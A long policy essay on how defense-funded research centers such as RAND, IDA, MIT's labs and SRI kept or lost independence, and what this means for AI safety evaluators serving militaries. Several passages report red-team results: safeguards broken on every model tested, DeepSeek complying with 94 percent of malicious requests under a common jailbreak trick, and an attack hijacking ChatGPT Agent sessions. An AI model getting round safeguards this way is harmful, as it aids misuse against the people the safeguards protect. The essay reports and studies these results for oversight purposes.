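In 1959 a House committee objected to a manufacturer's subsidiary supervising missile work for the Air Force and recommended turning the subsidiary into a nonprofit. The Air Force instead set up a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, in 1960 to take over much of the supervision. The subsidiary stayed with its parent, which could now compete more freely for missile and space contracts. The change again reassured companies that a competitor wouldn't misuse their secrets. But the Air Force was still both Aerospace's client and the buyer of the missiles Aerospace supervised.

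If one AI developer's subsidiary tested every model the Pentagon was considering buying, other developers would object at once, and Congress would probably listen to them. If the evaluator were instead too close to the Pentagon, no company would have the same incentive to complain, and those whose products passed might be pleased with the arrangement.

### RAND and the Air Force

RAND had some protection from its sponsor, but this came more from its original contract and its location than from its nonprofit status. The contract's $10 million gave researchers some security, and its subject was so broad that they could choose many of their own questions. They also worked thousands of miles from the officials who might have wanted to supervise them.

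In 1948 RAND expanded its research on air defense, but the Air Force decided that the work RAND was willing and able to do wouldn't meet its needs or schedule. The armed services asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to set up an air defense laboratory, which became Lincoln Laboratory, while RAND continued its background and analytical work. The Air Force got its laboratory without forcing RAND to become one, a much better outcome than when the Operations Research Office fell out with the Army.

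RAND later had the opposite problem when an Air Force project grew too large. A study of how people operate complex machines under stress led to a training system for air defense crews. The division that ran it also wrote computer programs and provided routine technical services, and it grew to twice the size of the rest of RAND. In 1957 RAND turned the division into a separate nonprofit, the System Development Corporation, because its basic purpose differed from RAND's, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. An AI safety group could do the same if a client kept asking for more routine help with its software, provided the group's managers were willing to give up the income.

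RAND's analysts also disagreed with Air Force policy. In a 1954 study, Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues warned that American bombers at overseas bases were vulnerable to a surprise Soviet attack. The Air Force had built its plans around those bases. Many officers resisted the study, but the Air Force eventually adopted much of its advice. In the 1960s several former RAND analysts joined the staff of the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and used methods they had developed at RAND to question expensive Air Force projects, including the B-70 bomber. This annoyed Air Force leaders, who had been paying for RAND's research.

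Herman Kahn, one of RAND's best-known nuclear strategists, left in 1961 to help found the Hudson Institute and charged that RAND was becoming its client's captive. He had reasons to be harsh, since he had clashed with RAND's managers and was setting up a competing organization. But people who are content with an organization's relationship with its client are less likely to notice problems with it.

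The bomber study is good evidence against a broad version of Kahn's charge, since a captive organization is unlikely to have told the Air Force that its bases were unsafe. But we can't infer much from it about RAND in 1961, when the relationship was seven years older. The study also gave advice on how to pursue an aim that RAND and the Air Force shared, the ability to retaliate against a Soviet attack. The Office of Technology Assessment describes successful centers as committed to their sponsor's objectives but "not always the policies." RAND seems to fit this description well. That much independence would suit an AI safety group that shares the Pentagon's objectives, but not one that wants to keep AI out of weapons.

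RAND reduced its reliance on the Air Force by finding other work. It already had some other defense clients, and from the late 1960s it expanded its research on civilian problems. It advised New York City on housing and on where to send fire engines, then ran a large experiment on how health insurance affects people's use of medical care. This gave RAND clients with no stake in its conclusions about bombers. But military work still provides most of its revenue.

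Civilian work probably helped RAND as an organization more than it helped its weapons analysts, because contracts for civilian research, such as fire engine studies, didn't pay those analysts' salaries.

The publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of American decisions about Vietnam, tested the relationship more severely. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had helped write the history, secretly photocopied RAND's copy in 1969 and later gave it to the press. The New York Times began publishing it in 1971. Ellsberg thought the public had a right to know that officials had misled them about the war.

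RAND hadn't approved the leak but suffered for it. The Air Force took control of the secret documents at RAND, and RAND's president, Henry Rowen, resigned, though RAND kept working for the Air Force. Any client would react strongly to a leak of its secrets, so it would be unfair to treat this as punishment for an unwelcome study. Still, the Air Force could restrict access to the documents much faster than it could have replaced RAND.

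### How sponsors grade the centers

The five study centers were well established at the Pentagon by the time GAO examined them in 2019. They received about $380 million in 2018, up from $320 million in 2013, not counting intelligence work. In a typical year they began about 600 projects for the Pentagon, which requested about 93 percent of them. Some of the rest came from Congress. Unlike RAND's early staff, who often chose their own questions, the centers worked mostly on questions the Pentagon gave them.

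Sponsors judged the centers' work mainly by sending questionnaires to the offices that had requested it. The Air Force asked clients to rate the value of RAND's projects from 1 ("very poor") to 10 ("very good"). IDA's clients used a five-point scale, while the Army asked whether projects by RAND's Arroyo Center were worth the money. The Army and the office that sponsored another RAND center both reported overwhelmingly positive answers.

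High scores may mean that the studies were excellent, but they can't measure the centers' independence, because a client may be as pleased with a dishonest study that agrees with it as with an honest one that helps it. An office may also give a center a 4 for value because an accurate finding embarrassed the office and delayed its program, so a center that never gets a 4 isn't necessarily doing its job well.

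The five-yearly reviews had a similar weakness. The Army's 2014 review of the Arroyo Center described 53 of the 114 projects the center had finished in four years. The Air Force's 2015 review of its RAND center highlighted 28 of 207, and an Air Force official told GAO that RAND had collected the examples itself. One was a study of aircraft repair that, according to the Air Force, helped it save up to $300 million a year. But readers can learn little from selected successes about the other 179 projects, including any that the Air Force ignored because it disliked the findings.

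Neither the Pentagon nor the sponsors kept track of whether anyone had followed the centers' recommendations. RAND had begun tracking this for its Air Force work in 2015, and the Navy was building a database. Some officials doubted that tracking would reveal a center's overall value, since many studies set out options or explain a problem without recommending anything. That is a fair point, but a record of rejected advice could still show whether a center stopped raising a problem after its client had dismissed it several times.

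Tracking whether sponsors follow a center's advice could also do harm if sponsors used it to grade the centers, because the easiest way for a center to score well would be to recommend what the sponsor already plans to do. A better test would compare a center's predictions with later events. For example, if an evaluator estimated that an AI system would make serious errors in 4 percent of cases, and it made them in 12 percent after the army fielded it, the estimate was far too low, even if the client was satisfied with the original report.

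### Dennis Blair and the F-22

A 2006 case involving the head of a center tested the conflict rules. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral, was president of IDA and sat on the board of EDO, which supplied missile launchers for the F-22 fighter. While he held both positions, IDA concluded that a plan to buy F-22s under a multiyear contract would save money. Supporters used the study to argue for the plan in Congress.

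The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, publicized Blair's role at EDO that July. Blair said the connection hadn't affected the study and hadn't seemed significant enough to require him to step aside. Senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. The inspector general found that Blair had violated IDA's conflict-of-interest standards by not disqualifying himself from the F-22 work, but hadn't influenced the results.

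Both findings can be true, because a rule against conflicts of interest is meant to apply without anyone having to work out a person's motives. Blair could therefore break it without changing any numbers. The inspector general's conclusion about the results is still important, because it means the case is not evidence that a contractor bought a favorable study.

Blair left EDO's board and then stepped down from IDA. In early 2007 the Pentagon introduced a common conflict-of-interest policy for its centers. Since fiscal year 1992, Congress had already barred the Pentagon from funding a center if any of its board members also sat on the board of a Pentagon contractor, unless the center had an approved conflict policy for its board. The Pentagon kept this restriction in its 2026 rules. The restriction leaves a lot to the center's policy, which won't help much if the center's president decides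 whether it applies to his or her own conflicts. An AI safety organization should give that decision to someone its chief executive can't fire.

The case also shows that the rules treat ties to industry as a conflict of interest, but not ties to the sponsor. Blair lost his position because he sat on a supplier's board. The Pentagon provided most of IDA's income and wanted Congress to approve the F-22 plan, but nobody had to disclose that as a conflict because IDA's purpose was to serve the Pentagon.

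### The weapons-testing cuts

In 2025 IDA found that its long relationship with the Pentagon guaranteed little. For years it had provided technical analysis to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks how weapons perform in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because it thought neither Congress nor the Pentagon was getting an independent view. By law, major weapons can't go into full production until the office has reported on them.

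On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes his decision to an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reported that he ordered an end to all contractor support by June 3, one week later. Hegseth expected the changes to save about $300 million a year.

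IDA's president, Norton Schwartz, told staff that the Pentagon had ended all of the institute's tasks for the testing office. IDA had thought such a decision unlikely. Schwartz wrote that the loss "impacts all of IDA" and that the institute could no longer keep its current staff, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. IDA's leaders decided to reduce the workforce but hadn't yet dismissed anyone when CBS News published the story.

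There is no good evidence that Hegseth was punishing IDA for a particular finding. The cuts applied to the whole testing office, and he may simply have thought that testing took too long. But an evaluator can lose work because a client loses patience with evaluation in general, and no conflict-of-interest policy will prevent that. Under the acquisition rules, sponsors are supposed to keep their support reasonably steady, but only as far as this fits the agency's needs.

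The Pentagon soon found that it needed some of what it had cut. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the testing office's authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 173 programs in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 in 2024, for several reasons. It relied on a data repository that IDA managed, and a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO also reported warnings that the loss of expertise could let weapons reach troops with undocumented problems.

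The data gave IDA some power in its relationship with the Pentagon, which couldn't easily do without them. That power may not last, because GAO asked whether the Pentagon should have its own repository instead of relying on IDA's. Its own repository would make sense for the government, which shouldn't lose its test results whenever it ends a contract, but it would make IDA easier to replace.

The centers as a group look more secure. Research spending at all federal centers, including civilian ones, passed $31 billion in fiscal year 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Surpassed $31 Billion* (2025). Ten years earlier it was $17.7 billion, not adjusted for inflation. These figures predate the 2025 cuts, but in 2026 the Pentagon reviewed nearly 90 research organizations, including its FFRDCs, and found no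 case for merging or closing them, according to DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise*.

So the Pentagon could value its research centers and still cut the work that checked its own weapons. The testing office kept mostly what the law required. Congress had given the office a statutory role, which Hegseth could shrink but not abolish. IDA's contract had no such protection. FFRDC status will not be enough for an AI evaluator that wants to keep testing military systems against its client's wishes. The evaluator will also need a law that requires the tests, and funding that the client can't withdraw in a week.

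## Classified work, publication and public trust

The Pentagon's testing office reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. Few AI evaluators are guaranteed a way to report to anyone besides their client. An evaluator could have secure funding, honest staff and a client that welcomes bad news, and still have no right to tell anyone else what it found.

Secrecy makes even good work hard to trust. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 AI models and finds serious faults in 20. If it publishes every fault, people can rely on the other 80 models. If its clients block half of the bad reports, 90 models will have no bad report against them, and one in nine of those will be faulty. If the clients block all the bad reports, no model will have one against it, and one in five will be faulty. Outsiders don't know how many reports the clients blocked, so they have reason to be wary of every model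 without a bad report, including the 80 sound ones.

Secret work can also make readers distrust an organization's public work. If an evaluator publishes a reassuring report on a chatbot, readers who know that the evaluator does secret work for an army may wonder what the report left out. The evaluator can't easily show that it left nothing out, because that could mean showing them the secret work.

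### Who can stop publication

Security officials, the office that ordered the work, or a company may have the power to block a defense report, so unpublished defense work is not always classified, though people often call it that.

Governments classify information when officials decide that disclosing it would harm national security. The evaluator can ask the officials to reconsider, but it can't release the information on its own, even after the contract ends, and staff who leak it may go to prison. Rules also limit what officials can classify. A 2009 US executive order, for example, forbade them to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But people who can't see the information will find it difficult to challenge the decision to classify it.

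A client's right to review drafts comes from the contract, and it can apply to findings that threaten nobody's security. If the client may only comment, the evaluator can publish over its objections, though it may worry about losing the next contract. If the client has to approve the text, the office that ordered the test can block a report because it is awkward. An evaluator can negotiate these terms before it signs, which it can't do with classification law.

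Confidentiality agreements protect information that one party shares with another, such as an unreleased AI model. Under such an agreement, the developer may be able to block publication even if the defense client has no objection. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR added that this wasn't true of the other reports on its website. The disclosure let readers decide how much to discount the report.

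Restrictions on publication can overlap. An evaluator that tests a developer's unreleased model on a ministry's secret files may need permission to publish the results from security officials, the office that ordered the test and the developer.

### MIT and its two laboratories

American universities had to decide what to do about secret military work in the late 1960s, when many of their students and professors opposed the Vietnam War. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran two large laboratories with military clients. Lincoln Laboratory worked on air defense, radar and communications. The Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance systems, including those for the Apollo moon missions and Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile with multiple nuclear warheads. According to Time's *Universities*, the two laboratories accounted for almost 70 percent of the $176 million that MIT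 spent on research in fiscal year 1969.

Radical students wanted MIT to give up all research aimed at killing people. More moderate critics objected that secret laboratories violated the principle of free inquiry, and that their growth had drawn talent away from problems such as housing and pollution.

In the spring of 1969 a 22-member panel recommended that MIT keep both laboratories but gradually shift them toward civilian problems. This required someone to judge which military projects were acceptable. All its members thought Poseidon had become unsuitable for a university laboratory because it was no longer basic research. But they split over vertical-takeoff aircraft, Time reported. Most saw a way to speed up travel between cities, while the linguist Noam Chomsky thought governments would use the aircraft mainly to put down rebellions. An AI safety organization that screened projects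 by likely use would have similar arguments about any general-purpose model.

In October 1969 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, said that the Instrumentation Laboratory's contract for work on the Polaris and Poseidon missiles would not be renewed. He also warned that MIT might have to cut its ties with the laboratories if it couldn't pay for the planned changes, according to The Harvard Crimson (1969). The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969) records that the laboratory's founder, Charles Stark Draper, challenged the new policy and retired as director.

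In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would keep Lincoln Laboratory but give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, which took Draper's name. The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* reported that the decision was based largely on an earlier order barring the laboratory from military research. The laboratory became an independent nonprofit on July 1, 1973, according to Draper Laboratory (1998).

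Separation did little to change what the Draper Laboratory worked on. The board that planned it wanted an arrangement that the laboratory's staff and research sponsors would accept, so the military clients had a say in the outcome. According to MIT's *Report of the President* (1972), the laboratory was already a separate division in 1970–71 and was still developing guidance equipment for the Air Force. Draper was back as its president, and a general about to retire from the Air Force's missile and space organization had agreed to become vice president.

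Draper had civilian projects too, including an ocean experiment and a contract with the carmaker Fiat. But only about four senior staff worked full time on medical research, and NASA's funding was shrinking. Draper later became the systems integrator for the entire guidance program of Trident II, another submarine-launched nuclear missile.

MIT kept control of Lincoln and tried to find more civilian work for it. The number of people working on air traffic control rose from 10 to 28 in a year, with about half of the support coming from outside defense. But MIT described Lincoln's civilian programs as a small fraction of the lab's total effort. According to MIT News, a faculty committee found in the 1980s that the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program, sponsored "a major fraction" of Lincoln's program. In fiscal year 1994, the Pentagon provided $275 million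 of Lincoln's $328 million, or 84 percent, according to Office of Technology Assessment figures.

MIT also remained closely involved in military research. In 1970–71 it spent about $62 million on campus research, $59 million at Lincoln Laboratory and $46 million at the Draper Laboratory. Without Draper, Lincoln would have accounted for almost half of MIT's research spending.

MIT did protect open research on its campus. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, when universities were again under pressure to restrict access to research, *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002) recommended that MIT allow no classified research on campus and said that no student should need a security clearance to write a thesis. MIT could keep to this more easily because it could do secret work elsewhere.

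### Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute

Stanford made a cleaner break with the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which it had set up in 1946 to help the region's economy through commercial research and to support the university's educational purposes. Companies didn't bring in enough money, and SRI needed about $600,000 in advances from Stanford to keep operating. A new director sought military contracts, which provided half of SRI's income by 1955, according to *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993). By 1965, government contracts made up 82 percent of revenue, and 78 percent of that was military, or about 64 percent of the total. SRI had moved far from its founding purpose while Stanford still owned it.

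Some of SRI's research concerned chemical weapons and the surveillance of insurgents in Thailand. In 1969 most members of a committee of students and professors recommended selling SRI to itself on condition that it avoid such "morally offensive" work. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and redirect its research instead, because they thought a sale would leave the main problem unsolved. SRI's employees had little sympathy for any restrictions.

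In May 1969 Stanford's trustees decided to separate SRI from the university without conditions, though they hoped it would do more for society. They thought restrictions would cripple a good research institute. Under the plan they published in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1 percent of its revenue each year, up to a total of $25 million. At SRI's 1969 revenue of $58 million, reaching that total would have taken 43 years.

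In April 1969, after protesters occupied an electronics laboratory for nine days, Stanford's academic senate passed rules that effectively banned classified research on campus. One campus laboratory closed, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts. Six others started their own businesses. The ban made the campus more open, but at least some of the secret research continued a few miles away, where the university did not control it.

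SRI stayed heavily involved in defense. Washington Technology's *2014 Top 100* (2014) lists $223.0 million in revenue for SRI, of which $143.4 million, or 64 percent, came from defense. Because the ranking covers government contractors, the better comparison is probably with the military's 78 percent share of SRI's government work in 1965, rather than with the overall defense share that year, which was also 64 percent. By that comparison, the share had fallen, but we can't attribute the fall to the separation, since the Cold War had also ended in the meantime.

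Both universities gained more open campuses, and both laboratories could continue the work their staff wanted to do. The losers were people who wanted less military research or some university control over it. MIT and Stanford were part of a wider change. Universities ran 10 of the Pentagon's 16 research centers in 1968 but only 2 of 10 by 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

Military money for university research also fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. *Retreating from Science* finds that the cuts reduced the number of university scientists, the number of new PhDs and the amount of research. These effects came from the general loss of funding, not from separating particular laboratories, but they show that losing a military patron can seriously harm university research.

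An AI safety organization could put its classified work in a separate company and promise that the parent would publish everything. Readers would have more reason to believe the promise if the two had different managers and staff. If the same people tested military systems and wrote the public reports, a separate legal name wouldn't reassure many readers. Separation also wouldn't help keep the new company to the parent's purpose.

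### Project Camelot

The Army's Project Camelot hurt researchers who had nothing to do with it. American University in Washington ran the Special Operations Research Office (SORO) for the Army. In 1964 SORO began planning Camelot, a study of what causes revolutions and how governments could prevent them. The Army expected to spend $4 million to $6 million on it over three to four years, an enormous sum for social science. According to *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007), many of the project's researchers hoped to persuade the government to rely less on force.

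Camelot wasn't classified. *Project Camelot and Chile* (Horowitz, 1967) reprints a description of the project that SORO sent to scholars in December 1964. But in the spring of 1965 Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist who had agreed to assess whether research in Chile was feasible, told Chilean scholars that the civilian National Science Foundation was funding the project. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching in Santiago, had turned down an invitation to join Camelot. He had a document that named the Army as the sponsor, and he showed Chilean colleagues that Nutini was lying.

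Chilean newspapers called Camelot a Pentagon plot, and the lower house of Congress began an investigation. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, canceled the project on July 8, 1965, before it had properly begun. Chile hadn't been on the list of countries SORO was considering for detailed study.

Chilean legislators denounced the research of Dale Johnson, an American who was studying Chilean industrialists, as "Yankee espionage", although he had no part in Camelot. The head of the University of Chile's journalism school had to cancel an opinion survey after early inquiries suggested that people wouldn't cooperate. In *A Year After Camelot*, the journalist Diuguid (1966) reported from Santiago that the few polls that continued met more refusals, especially from educated people. In one poll, only 16 percent of those interviewed had heard of Camelot, but they were the best educated, and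 all of them condemned it.

The damage was limited. American academics were still coming to Chile a year later, and the US ambassador told Diuguid that the effects were milder than he had expected. Rivalries among Chilean scholars had also fed the scandal. But Johnson and the pollsters couldn't have protected themselves by being honest about their own funding, because people had learned that an American researcher might lie about it. Similarly, if one AI evaluator hid a military client, hospitals or foreign governments could become reluctant to share data with any evaluator.

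Because Camelot was unclassified, an invited scholar had access to the document that exposed the lie. The Pentagon responded by ordering officials to classify documents that mentioned American involvement in other countries' internal conflicts. Researchers could publish individual tasks, but not how those tasks fitted into the larger military aim. The Army barred SORO's staff from speaking publicly about their work, and several senior researchers left. The Army continued much of the research as smaller, seemingly unconnected studies.

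Rohde disputes the common view that Project Camelot turned American social scientists against military funding. Many of them defended the project, and she attributes its cancellation mainly to a turf war between the State Department and the Pentagon. The social scientists complained more about a new State Department panel that reviewed research abroad for diplomatic risks. The panel refused only six of 284 studies in its first two years, but it imposed extra conditions on 40 percent of cases in its first year, often a higher level of classification. This outside check on the Pentagon therefore made some of the research harder for the public to see.

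### What AI evaluators publish and withhold

AI evaluators usually publish their conclusions, as Scale AI did with its chemistry test, but withhold material that could help an attacker or let developers train their models to pass. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute reported that its researchers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. The time the researchers needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. The institute didn't publish the working attacks.

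Readers have to take the exact times on trust, but other researchers can check the general claim because many of these models are open to the public. They can attack the models themselves and would probably notice if the institute's account was badly wrong. They couldn't do that with a model that only an army uses. An evaluator's record on public models is therefore some evidence of its competence, but weak evidence of how frankly it reports on military ones.

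Evaluators publish much less about nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US nuclear weapons agency, was testing its models for nuclear risks but that the company did not publish the results. That August, Anthropic described a filter it had developed with the agency to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. The public did not learn how much help the unfiltered model could give a bomb maker.

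Evaluators also choose which models to write about. In September 2025 the US institute published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Outsiders can check this because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. But the US government has an interest in publicizing a Chinese rival's weaknesses, so an equally detailed report on the faults of a model the Pentagon was buying would be better evidence of independence.

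### When secrecy is justified

Some findings should stay secret. Most scientific results become more useful when more people can check and build on them, but a working method for getting weapon instructions out of a model can do great harm if even one reader misuses it. So can details of a flaw that would let an enemy blind a targeting system already in use. An evaluator that published these would fail in its mission of reducing harm.

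This argument is much stronger for the details of an attack than for the fact that a system is unsafe. Legislators can ask why the army bought the system without knowing how the attack works. Some cases are harder, such as the hypothetical language model, whose weakness an enemy could exploit from even a general description. In that case, the evaluator could privately warn the hospital that used the same model, if the evaluator's agreement with the ministry allowed it.

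A public summary is the simplest compromise, but it can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Around 1970, Stanford students compared professors' descriptions of about 100 Pentagon contracts with the Pentagon's own. The professors' descriptions emphasized broad scientific questions, while the Pentagon's emphasized military uses. Both may have been accurate, but someone who read only the professors' versions would not have learned why the Pentagon funded the work.

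The evaluator should therefore name the client and the intended use in its summary, and state how many findings it withheld and at whose request. In the example of 100 models, if the evaluator disclosed that clients had blocked 10 bad reports, readers could work out that one in nine of the apparently sound models was faulty, though not which ones.

Outside reviewers with security clearances could read the full report and say publicly whether the summary was fair. They also need to be independent of the client. After Camelot, the Pentagon asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise it on social research, and funded the committee with more than $40,000 in the first year. The Pentagon's research chief, Harold Brown, mainly wanted help making projects acceptable to foreign governments and scholars. The academy's president expected members to explain "and if necessary, defend"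 the scientific content of the Pentagon's programs. Reviewers of AI tests would be more useful if a legislature or a public auditor appointed and paid them, and if they could publicly disagree with a summary even when they couldn't say why.

Delayed release suits flaws that someone can fix. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the US institute had found an attack that took over sessions of its ChatGPT Agent about half the time. OpenAI had fixed the problem within one business day of learning about it, so publication gave attackers little help. A defense ministry might need years to replace a faulty weapon, and some weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so a set deadline won't always be safe.

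The contract could let the evaluator publish after 90 days unless a security official outside the purchasing office classifies the finding or extends the delay in writing. The purchasing office would then have to persuade that official that publication was dangerous, and couldn't suppress an embarrassing report by failing to answer.

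## AI safety institutes and consultancies that work for defense

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, and both test AI models for dangers to national security and work with defense bodies. But the British institute was still publishing some of its research in 2026, while the American one stopped releasing its evaluations in June 2026. Working with defense alone can't explain this difference.

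### Britain's AI Security Institute

Ministers launched the British institute to explore "all the risks" of AI, including social harms, as eWeek pointed out when the name changed. Peter Kyle's decision in February 2025 to drop bias and freedom of speech therefore narrowed its original purpose. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* covered the objections. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, partly through a program supporting new ways to reduce it. That work is useful, but it doesn't replace testing the leading models for bias, which the institute was well placed to do.

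Crime became a larger part of the agenda. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including the production of child sexual abuse images. Kyle also told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not they were freely available. The agenda still included one of the oldest concerns in AI safety. Kyle warned in his letter that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Someone who mainly wants to prevent catastrophic accidents could accept this agenda, whatever they thought of the new name.

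In the UK government announcement, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". That may be true of most of its testing, but the goal set in 2023 was wider, and dropping bias narrowed it.

In the announcement, Kyle described the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as assessing the "risks" of advanced AI, and in the letter as assessing its "dual-use scientific capabilities". An army can use a test of whether a model can help design a toxic chemical to learn what to defend against, but it may also learn what the model is good for. Neither description includes approving models for the armed forces. Kyle didn't say how many people worked on the partnership, who chose the tests or who decided what to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether the laboratory's questions have displaced the institute's own.

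The AI Now Institute criticized the partnership through its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025). She welcomed the possibility that the British institute would examine the dangers of using advanced AI in defense, such as adversaries extracting sensitive data from a model. But she feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to systems being cleared too early. So far there is no public example of the British institute clearing a military system.

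The institute's publications are also hard to judge. It keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Even if it published more reports every year, the number it withheld could be growing faster. It has been blunt about AI companies in public, reporting that it broke the safeguards of every system it tested. But it hasn't published a comparable finding about a system that British forces use. Doing so would be a better test of its independence from defense.

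The institute's staff have ties to both intelligence and industry. Adam Beaumont, one of its leaders, was a top AI officer at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his holdings to avoid a conflict of interest. Many of the researchers gave up far higher pay at AI companies. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented the institute as a place to study AI's dangers away from the industry's conflicts of interest, but people who came from those companies may well return to them. That prospect seems more likely to divide loyalties than one leader's career in intelligence. It would be stronger evidence of drift if a group of researchers had objected to the defense partnership and then left, but no such group has come forward.

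### The American center

The American institute turned toward national security under President Biden, setting up its taskforce with the Pentagon and other agencies in 2024. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable dangers, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It got its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in 2026.

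NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the center, explained in May how it tests models for national security. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback, and the center can run tests in classified settings. Pentagon staff may therefore help with the tests, but that doesn't mean the Pentagon orders them.

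By then the center was losing control over who led it. In April the White House had removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

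In June, administration officials told the center to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. A letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) describes the order, which President Trump issued on June 2. The order directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. One of those agencies was the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon.

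This gives a defense body a large part in AI testing. Secrecy has a reasonable purpose here, because detailed results could help attackers, but the halt in publication also covered the center's overall conclusions about which models were safe. In August the administration finalized a set of voluntary hacking tests. According to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, an official didn't immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results.

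The halt is the clearest sign of drift at either institute. Nobody announced it as a new mission, and members of Congress had to ask what had happened. By early November 2026 it had lasted about five months, so it could still be temporary. It would be much harder to excuse if it continued through a second annual budget.

The other signs are less clear. The government chose chemistry as the subject of the center's first test with Scale AI, but their partnership dates from February 2025, before Lutnick changed the center's name and priorities. Scale published the results in October 2026, when the center was releasing nothing. Scale had tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best scored about 67 percent, FedScoop reported. A partner that can publish on its own gives the public some protection if the government wants to withhold results.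 But the public then learns only what the company chooses to release, and Scale would like to sell the government more tests.

Without the center's reports, outsiders can't tell whether its findings have softened, but they can see that it has become weaker. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and the head of NIST is also its acting director, according to ABC News. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Closer ties to the president might bring the center more money and attention, as some people think, but the White House would also find it easier to suppress a report by people who worked there.

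The NSA has gained a role, but the center's political superiors are the ones known to have removed the director and stopped the reports. Refusing all defense work wouldn't have protected the center from them.

### Faculty

Faculty is a London consultancy that tested models for the British institute while helping to build AI for military drones. It began debating the ethics of defense work in 2019, and in 2021 it hired Andrew van der Lem, a former civil servant, to see whether it could find military clients. By March 2025, his team had about 70 of the company's 400 employees.

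Some of the work sounds mundane. Coulter describes a project for the Ministry of Defence's AI center that saved bandwidth by working out how often satellites needed to send information back to Earth. The drone work with Hadean was more controversial and, according to Morning Star, included exploring how drones could operate in autonomous swarms. Jolly (2025) reports in *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* that a defense partner also credited Faculty with experience of putting AI models onto drones.

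Van der Lem defended all this by saying that the military keeps the country safe and won't benefit from new technology if companies hold back. He told Coulter that Faculty works only for countries allied with Britain and that its employees may opt out of defense projects. He estimated that "dozens" might do so but said that nobody had threatened to quit. He also said that false positives matter a great deal in military work because models are biased, and that "you think about it all the time."

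An opt-out is fair to employees and has probably helped Faculty keep people who dislike military work, but it is much less useful for deciding which projects the company should refuse. The staff most likely to object to a drone contract are the ones who opt out of it, so the people who remain may hear fewer objections than they would have without the rule. A project that ten employees refuse can still go ahead with ten others. Faculty's limit on countries rules out some clients, but it wouldn't stop Faculty from building a dangerous weapon for an ally.

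In the Guardian in January 2025, Jolly quoted people who were concerned about Faculty's military work because of the company's ties to the government. When Coulter asked about the story, van der Lem said that "lots of people got in touch and treated it as an advert." If so, potential clients liked the drone work, but that doesn't address the concern about conflicting interests.

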